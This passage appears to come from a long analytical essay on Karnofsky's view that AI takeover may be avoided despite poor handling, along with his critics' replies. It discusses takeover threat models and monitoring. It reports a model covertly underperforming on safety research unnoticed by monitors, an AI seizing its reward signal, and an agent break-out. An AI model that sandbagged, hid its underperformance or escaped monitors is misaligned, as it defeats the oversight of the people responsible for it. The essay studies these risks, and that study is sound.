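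On this view, Karnofsky's workforce never gets started, because by the time the new AIs could contribute to alignment research, they could much more easily invent superintelligence. Superintelligence would take only a little more tinkering, while alignment would still need difficult conceptual work. Byrnes therefore returns to pivotal acts, or to very powerful AIs with good motives that do what they think is best. One commenter replied that they expect a weaker, clumsier version of the new AI to come first, running on enormous computers and perhaps combined with language models. The commenter expects this version to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. That reply is plausible, but evidence from language models can't refute Byrnes's scenario, because it concerns an AI nobody has built.

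The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the blog Wait But Why each used a chart that placed a bird, a chimp, a "village idiot" and Einstein along a line. The last two almost touched, which implied that AI would move quickly from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. "I think that chart is just falsified," Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in July 2025, citing the record of language models. He thought AI had reached the bird's level around GPT-2, in about 2019, and had passed the village idiot's by GPT-4, in 2023. By the time of the interview, researchers had had more than two years with AIs that were clever enough to be worth studying but not clever enough to hide everything they did.

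Since then AI has solved mathematical problems that the best human mathematicians could not. An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, less than four years after GPT-4. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. Karnofsky was right that AI did not go from the village idiot to Einstein in days, and the years it took gave safety researchers real systems to work on. He had left open how much longer the period would last, and in mathematics it lasted only a little longer.

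AI may also move through the rest of the human range quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If these forecasts are right, Karnofsky's plan could have about as little time as Davidson's analysis suggested between AIs that can do most safety research and AIs far more capable than their supervisors.

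### Whether a few dangerous AIs could beat many safe ones

Even a long interval might not help if attackers have a decisive advantage. The essay answers Byrnes on this point in a footnote about his 2022 post *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* Byrnes summarizes the argument in the 2024 revision of *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* He writes that an AI that has escaped control can steal, lie, and cause wars, pandemics or blackouts, and doesn't have to get people with different beliefs and goals to agree on anything. Well-behaved AIs have to defend the world without such methods, and there may be a period before any of them exist.

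Karnofsky points out that capable people who want to cause mass destruction, even at great cost to themselves, are rare but do exist, and they have not brought civilization down. Individuals who did enormous damage mostly did it by building a following or taking over a government. He adds that if aligned AIs greatly outnumbered misaligned ones, even a small number of human survivors might be enough to stop a takeover. He also thinks a misaligned AI is less likely to attack if it expects to lose, though that won't deter one that expects to be deleted anyway.

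Byrnes draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He suspects that people are still here largely because the most ambitious, intelligent and methodical among them have not been trying to kill everyone. If so, past failures by less capable attackers are weak evidence about a capable and determined AI. He also doubts that outnumbering an opponent is enough to win. Cortés gained control in Mexico although the native population outnumbered his men 5,000 to 1, and Stalin would have lost a fight against all other Russians combined but never had to fight them all at once. But in both cases the majority did not act together. Karnofsky's aligned AIs would be looking for the threat from the start, so these examples are stronger evidence against relying on numbers alone than against his plan.

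Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours interview, raised the separate worry that the most reckless developer may decide the outcome. A company might have the best model because it spends the least on safety, and if that model went rogue, the more careful companies' AIs might be too weak to stop it. Terrorists could look for the model with the fewest safeguards. Countries might hand military power to AI sooner than they would like because they fear falling behind.

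Karnofsky answered Wiblin with an analogy to police and criminals. Criminals ignore rules that bind the police, yet the rule of law mostly survives because far more people and resources support it. He imagined three leading AI companies with reasonable precautions, a less careful group behind them, and some developers with no precautions at all. If the leaders' AIs ran most of the economy and worked to detect and sabotage the dangerous ones, he would put the chance of a good result above 50%. A rogue developer might set off its own intelligence explosion later, but it would start behind and with fewer resources. He accepted that if the careless companies are not behind, "then we do have a problem". His reply therefore works only if the more careful companies lead, which is not guaranteed.

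Biology is the hardest case. Society survives the murders that police fail to prevent because they are rare and each does limited harm, but an engineered disease might need to succeed only once. Karnofsky notes that biological weapons have never played out this way. Wiblin suspects that attack may beat defense here, but has heard plausible ideas for reversing that. Even after killing a great many people, an attacker would have to defeat the aligned AIs and the survivors to take over, so Karnofsky's narrow thesis could still hold after a catastrophic plague.

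### Whether AIs will do good safety work

The argument so far assumes that safe AIs would do useful safety research if people asked for it. The agents that outdid human researchers on known faults showed that AIs can do this when there is a score to improve. But in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some safety research than on comparable capabilities research, and that the model did not disclose this. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

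A model need not seek power to behave this way, and a human employee with doubts about a task might do the same. But if AIs quietly hold back on safety research and not on capabilities research, every increase in AI labor favors capabilities research over safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no such gap, so the problem is not inherent to AI labor, although OpenAI did not find its exact cause.

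Willing AIs may also lack judgment. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals, for 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers estimated 77% for humans. Newer models did no better in a rerun that Sarah Wang described in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026). The human figure shows that the task is hard and the expert labels are uncertain. Even so, models improved greatly at mathematics that year without a matching improvement in choosing between safety proposals. A million person-years of research are worth much less if people have to find the good ideas in it themselves, and Byrnes points out that people have often been impressed by alignment ideas that were wrong.

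Poor judgment would damage some of Karnofsky's routes more than others. People can test whether a security patch works, and they can inspect a demonstration of dangerous behavior without trusting the AI that produced it. An alignment method meant to keep working on AI far beyond human level is much harder to check, because that AI does not exist yet.

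## Can a badly handled risk still end well?

In "Success without dignity", Karnofsky expects society's handling of AI risk to be a "dumpster fire". He predicts that people will leave many good measures unused and do a lot of silly things. He also expects developers to find ways around safety standards, and even the best AI companies to employ some reckless people who do frightening things. But he denies that catastrophe automatically follows, just as a person sleeping under a bed net with gaping holes may still not get malaria.

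### Who has to prove what

Karnofsky treats "luck could be enough" as the default. He puts the burden of proof on people who are nearly certain of AI takeover, because takeover is only one specific outcome among many.

Soares starts from the opposite assumption. In a 2022 post, written before the essay, he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks most possible futures end in ruin and few lead to survival, and he complained that people took him to be predicting a narrow chain of disasters. In his model, people survive only if a leading developer has a workable plan for using AGI to protect the world and enough time to carry it out. Its researchers have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure. Nobody can leak the technology, and governments must not get in the way. Soares calls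 this a toy model and grants that success on one point can make up for failure on another.

Almost any outcome sounds specific when described in enough detail. A particular beginner losing to a chess grandmaster is a specific event, but it is also nearly certain, because people know a great deal about such games. The pessimists would need similarly strong knowledge about AI, so Karnofsky is right that they need to give an argument. However, his point about the burden of proof works only against near-certainty, and doesn't help anyone choose between a 20% and a 60% chance of takeover.

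One step in the pessimists' argument in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), published a few weeks after the essay but not in reply to it, is that AI could quickly outperform people at science and engineering. AI has several possible advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, and any one of them might be enough. Software can also use more computing power as it becomes available, and engineers can optimize an AI for mathematics, which evolution never did for the brain. This step looks strong after AI's mathematical results in 2026. But ruin also requires that AIs place no value on human survival, want to kill people, and be able to do it. There may be many routes to each condition, but all three conditions have to hold.

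### Messy successes

Karnofsky's optimism rests partly on an intuition that most successful human ventures look terrible up close, including organizations he helped to build. He mentions the eradication of smallpox, recent progress in solar power, and the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he added COVID. He thought most of the policy response made little sense and may have done harm, but vaccines arrived quickly and greatly reduced the danger.

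Karnofsky chose these cases from among the successes, so they show that a badly handled problem can still end well, but not how often that happens. Estimating how often would also require counting the badly handled problems that ended in disaster.

Most of the cases also allowed repeated attempts. Health workers who failed to stop smallpox in one place could go back, and solar panels became cheaper over decades. COVID killed millions of people before the vaccines came, but most people were still alive to use them. Nuclear war is the closest match to a risk with no second try, but a single detonation would not have ended civilization. If a war had ended it, nobody would be left to count that as a failure. Nuclear weapons also can't make their own plans, as an advanced AI might.

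How well the analogies fit therefore depends on whether people get to practice on AIs too weak to take over. Karnofsky thinks they do, and that a failed takeover attempt by one of these AIs would be a useful warning. Yudkowsky's "first critical try" comes later, when an AI is strong enough to take over, and none of the analogies shows that lessons from weaker AIs will still apply then.

Soares had already drawn the opposite lesson from COVID. He pointed out that the US government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought and told citizens not to use it. He concluded that expecting an AI disaster to make governments act sensibly is wishful thinking. He and Karnofsky largely agree about the policy, but Karnofsky puts more weight on the vaccines that made up for it. The analogy is weak here, because vaccine makers had a mature science, while Karnofsky himself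 calls the science of making AI safe immature.

### Plans that look 40% likely to work

Yudkowsky thinks luck is much less likely to help than Karnofsky does. In the "dignity" post, he grants that his picture of AI is bound to be wrong in places, but says surprises make problems harder more often than easier. When engineers misunderstand something basic about rockets, he argues, the rocket usually explodes earlier than expected rather than reaching its target on half the fuel. He adds that if a plan in a complicated, untested field seems 40% likely to work, its real chance is zero. Even a plan that seemed certain to work, both to him and to others, might have a 50% chance.

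The rocket comparison assumes that few outcomes would count as success. If that were true, the comparison would seriously weaken Karnofsky's sketch, which consists almost entirely of things that "could work". But Karnofsky isn't relying on any one plan, and he thinks many different outcomes would count as success. If he is right about that, a surprise could easily help.

The 40% rule can't be a general law either. An AI that tries to take over the world is also carrying out a complicated, untested plan against opponents who may surprise it. If such plans have no real chance when they look 40% likely to succeed, many takeover attempts should fail too. Yudkowsky could answer that a superintelligence would judge its own chances far better than people judge theirs. That answer is good for a superintelligence but much weaker for the roughly human-level AIs in the first half of Karnofsky's story.

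### How the objections combine

Karnofsky gives each of his three main objections (a fast takeoff, an advantage for attackers, and dangerous ambitions in any capable AI) a probability below 50%. If each had a 50% chance of being true, independently of the others, and any one of them ruled out success, the chance of success would be 12.5%. That supports "more than 10%" but is far too low to support "probably fine".

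The result depends heavily on how correlated the objections are. As a middle case, suppose the world is equally likely to be hard or easy. Each objection is 80% likely to be right in a hard world and 20% likely in an easy one. Each is still 50% likely to be right overall, but the objections now tend to be right or wrong together.

| How the three objections relate | Chance of avoiding takeover |
|---|---|
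| Any one is fatal, and they are independent | 12.5% |
| Any one is fatal, and the world is hard or easy | 26% |
| Any one is fatal, and all are right or all are wrong | 50% |
| Takeover requires at least two, and they are independent | 50% |
| Takeover requires all three, and they are independent | 87.5% |

The last two rows matter because Karnofsky says people usually argue from "some combination" of the objections. For example, a fast takeoff might not be fatal if the resulting AIs had no dangerous ambitions. Someone could accept each of his estimates and still think takeover either very likely or fairly unlikely.

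Soares accepts that his conditions for survival are correlated, mostly through how competent humanity is. He also accepts that, however many problems he lists, his estimate of survival therefore can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks that chance is small, because he expects people to handle AI about as badly as they handle everything else.

The table covers only the three objections and leaves out other routes to takeover. A reader who had published a paper on the subject suggested one in a reply to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Karnofsky hopes that training will lead an AI to do what its supervisor wants rather than whatever earns the most reward. The reader argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would have to test different ideas about what produces its reward, or it would fail at some tasks. Even if it thought that satisfying the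 supervisor was the more likely answer, it might try to seize control of the reward signal if it had little to lose by trying and was planning far enough ahead. The reader added that the AI might not try this in some simple settings, such as a chess game. The objection applies mainly to AIs that plan over long periods, which developers may be able to avoid building for a while.

### Small improvements or a miracle

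Karnofsky thinks humanity could be fine even if its efforts to reduce AI risk go about as badly as possible, and could be doomed even if they go as well as anyone could reasonably expect. So every bit of alignment research, monitoring and security work helps. Much of it needs people who communicate well, understand current AI and have a good reputation with regulators, not only people with rare intellectual talent. He thinks many people in the field instead believe humanity is doomed without a miracle, and conclude that almost nothing matters except buying time and finding brilliant people who might have unexpectedly great ideas.

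Karnofsky suspects that the first attitude is self-serving because it suits people who dislike public relations and would rather do or fund revolutionary intellectual work. He says he usually dislikes making such accusations, but he finds it strange to think that this kind of work is all that matters for almost any goal. The attitude could be self-serving and still be right, and one could suspect Karnofsky of something similar. In a footnote, he gives working for an AI company and speeding up AI as an example of something that might make matters worse but still be right, and he took a job at an AI company less than two years later.

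Yudkowsky doesn't quite hold the view Karnofsky describes. In a November 2021 discussion quoted in *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*, he saw no way out "through hard work alone" and hoped for a miracle that would violate some part of his model. But he thought preparing for an unknown miracle probably meant doing better in the scenario he expected. In the "dignity" post, he gives credit even for research he expects to fail, since a warning that managers ignore is still better than no warning.

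Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagree more about how much such work achieves. Both think partial measures are worth something, but Yudkowsky places humanity at the bottom of the success curve, where each measure adds almost nothing to the chance of survival.

Rob Wiblin put a stronger version of the pessimistic argument to Karnofsky in the 80,000 Hours interview. Some pessimists think survival requires a hundred different things and humanity is doing perhaps half of them, so doing a few more would still leave it far short. Karnofsky said he had tried hard to understand their view and failed. His best guess was that they expect any powerful AI to ruthlessly optimize the world for something, and everyone to die unless that goal is exactly right. He thinks AIs may instead have a mixture of drives, some bad, as people do.

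Even if safety has a sharp threshold, partial measures still have value when we don't know roughly where it is. Suppose survival requires some number of measures from 1 to 100, each number is equally likely, and people have taken 50. One more then raises the chance of survival by a percentage point. But if we were certain that the threshold was above 90, the next 40 measures wouldn't improve the odds at all. So the pessimists need to be confident both that safety has a threshold and that reaching it requires far more than people are doing.

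### Less dignity, more hope

Around the beginning of 2025, Karnofsky wrote a private memo called "Less Dignity, More Hope", which he discussed in the interview that July. In 2023 the world had seemed to be starting to take the risk seriously. Leading researchers and the heads of the top AI companies had signed a letter about extinction, and Britain had held an international summit. Since then, he said, even moderate attempts at regulation had met "incredible hostility", and politicians had tried to stop US states from regulating AI without setting federal rules.

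His hope came mostly from the technology, including the years AI had spent near human level and its training on short tasks. In the memo he also imagined plotting a takeover while three other AIs watched him and someone probed his brain with some success. He thought his cause would feel pretty hopeless. A superintelligence could get around all this, but he expected that to take abilities far above human level. The thought experiment assumes that the watchers notice what matters. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research, although that model was not attempting a takeover.

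Wiblin asked how far the world was from a rational response to AI. Karnofsky rated humanity's handling of it, on a scale from 0 to 10, as "Probably pretty close to a 0." He also said we would probably get a happy ending even if we did a horrible job. The written summary of the interview puts his odds at roughly 50/50. He was a little inconsistent himself, because just before saying a happy ending was probable, he said he didn't know whether it was the easier story to tell overall. He called his view a subjective guess.

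This doesn't necessarily mean that he had become much more optimistic, because "more than 10%" was only a minimum. But saying that success will "probably" happen requires much more support than saying its chance is above 10%. If the three objections are independent and any one is fatal, success has a 50% chance only if each objection is no more than about 21% likely to hold. If they are more likely than that, they have to be closely related, or takeover has to require more than one of them.

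Wiblin also objected that even if people solve alignment, they may misuse AI, let a small group seize power, or treat the AIs terribly, so surviving one risk doesn't mean surviving the next. Karnofsky replied that the risks are not so independent, because cooperative AIs could help with all of them. He also said that someone before the industrial revolution could have made a similar list, and much of it would have come true without ending civilization. He expects real harm from AI, but he doesn't think it is 50% likely that someone will use AI to take over the world forever.

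### Partial measures at Anthropic

Karnofsky has since put his preference for partial measures into practice. In 2023 he worked with the evaluation group METR to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, in which a company states what safeguards its models will need as they become more dangerous. Many people took Anthropic's policy as a promise to pause development if the company could not provide those safeguards, although the policy had an escape clause. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the implied promise. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on the new version. It consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, regular risk reports, and a roadmap of goals meant to be ambitious but achievable.

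Writing in his own name, Karnofsky said the old policy worked best when its goals were difficult but possible. For example, he credited it with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. But the policy seemed to require that Anthropic eventually protect its models from hackers working for governments. He saw no plausible way to do that in the next two years without something like a long pause, which he thought would mostly help less careful competitors. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not yet reached the dangerous thresholds, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

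He also thought the evidence might stay unclear for a long time. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from weapons was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky feared that a company pausing in such a situation would seem to be raising a false alarm.

He drew the connection to the older dispute himself, writing that he doesn't think in terms of a logistic success curve on which companies either adopt dramatically better measures or face almost certain disaster. He referred readers to the 2025 interview but did not cite "Success without dignity".

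The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026), thought Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep its old commitments. But he argued that it had broken promises people had relied on and had made future cooperation harder. He saw the new goals as useful statements of intent that would hardly bind the company when safety became expensive. He objected to Karnofsky treating critics' anger as another reason to give up the old commitments, because that anger was supposed to enforce them. He also noted a tension in Karnofsky's case. If governments find it easiest to require what companies already do, then weaker company commitments reduce what governments can easily require.

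Both men have a point. The old policy achieved something real, and a promise that a company will break may be worse than a modest goal it will meet. But the measures that survived were the ones Anthropic could keep while still competing. If avoiding an AI takeover requires measures that would put a company at a much greater disadvantage, this episode suggests that voluntary policies will not be enough.

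### How the pessimists' forecasts have held up

Yudkowsky had expected this. In a reaction that Mowshowitz quotes, he said that, as far as he could recall, AI companies had almost always broken promises to do expensive safety work when the time came to do it. He remembered one exception, Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers so that he could sell DeepMind to Google with an ethics board. Yudkowsky said Google then broke its side of the promise.

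Yudkowsky's technical forecasts are harder to judge. In the spring of 2026, a LessWrong writer who is not an alignment researcher reread all 43 points of *AGI Ruin*. The writer still agreed with most of them but was much less impressed than before. Yudkowsky had argued that useful abilities readily bring unwanted ones with them. The writer replied that companies were spending billions of dollars to train models in particular skills, and that the models improved at those skills much faster than at everything else. Coding agents also accepted new instructions partway through a task without resisting. The writer's main complaint was that much of the argument depended on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful", which made it hard to say what evidence would count against it.

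The writer thought Paul Christiano had done better. Christiano, an alignment researcher who had answered Yudkowsky's list in 2022, had expected developers to train AIs on many short tasks. He had also expected AIs to speed up research by working closely with people well before they could do research alone.

Other LessWrong users disagreed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, argued that AIs were improving most at software engineering and AI research, the very abilities that make them dangerous, and were still poor at the conceptual work that alignment needs. Another reader said the danger might stay near zero through several generations of models and then rise sharply, so a run of harmless models would be little evidence that the next one is safe. The July break-out by OpenAI's agents, which happened after the review, also makes the good behavior of coding agents less reassuring.

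Christiano's view that takeoff will be gradual may not hold up either. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year. One commenter who had just spoken to him said he now thought this only 40% likely.
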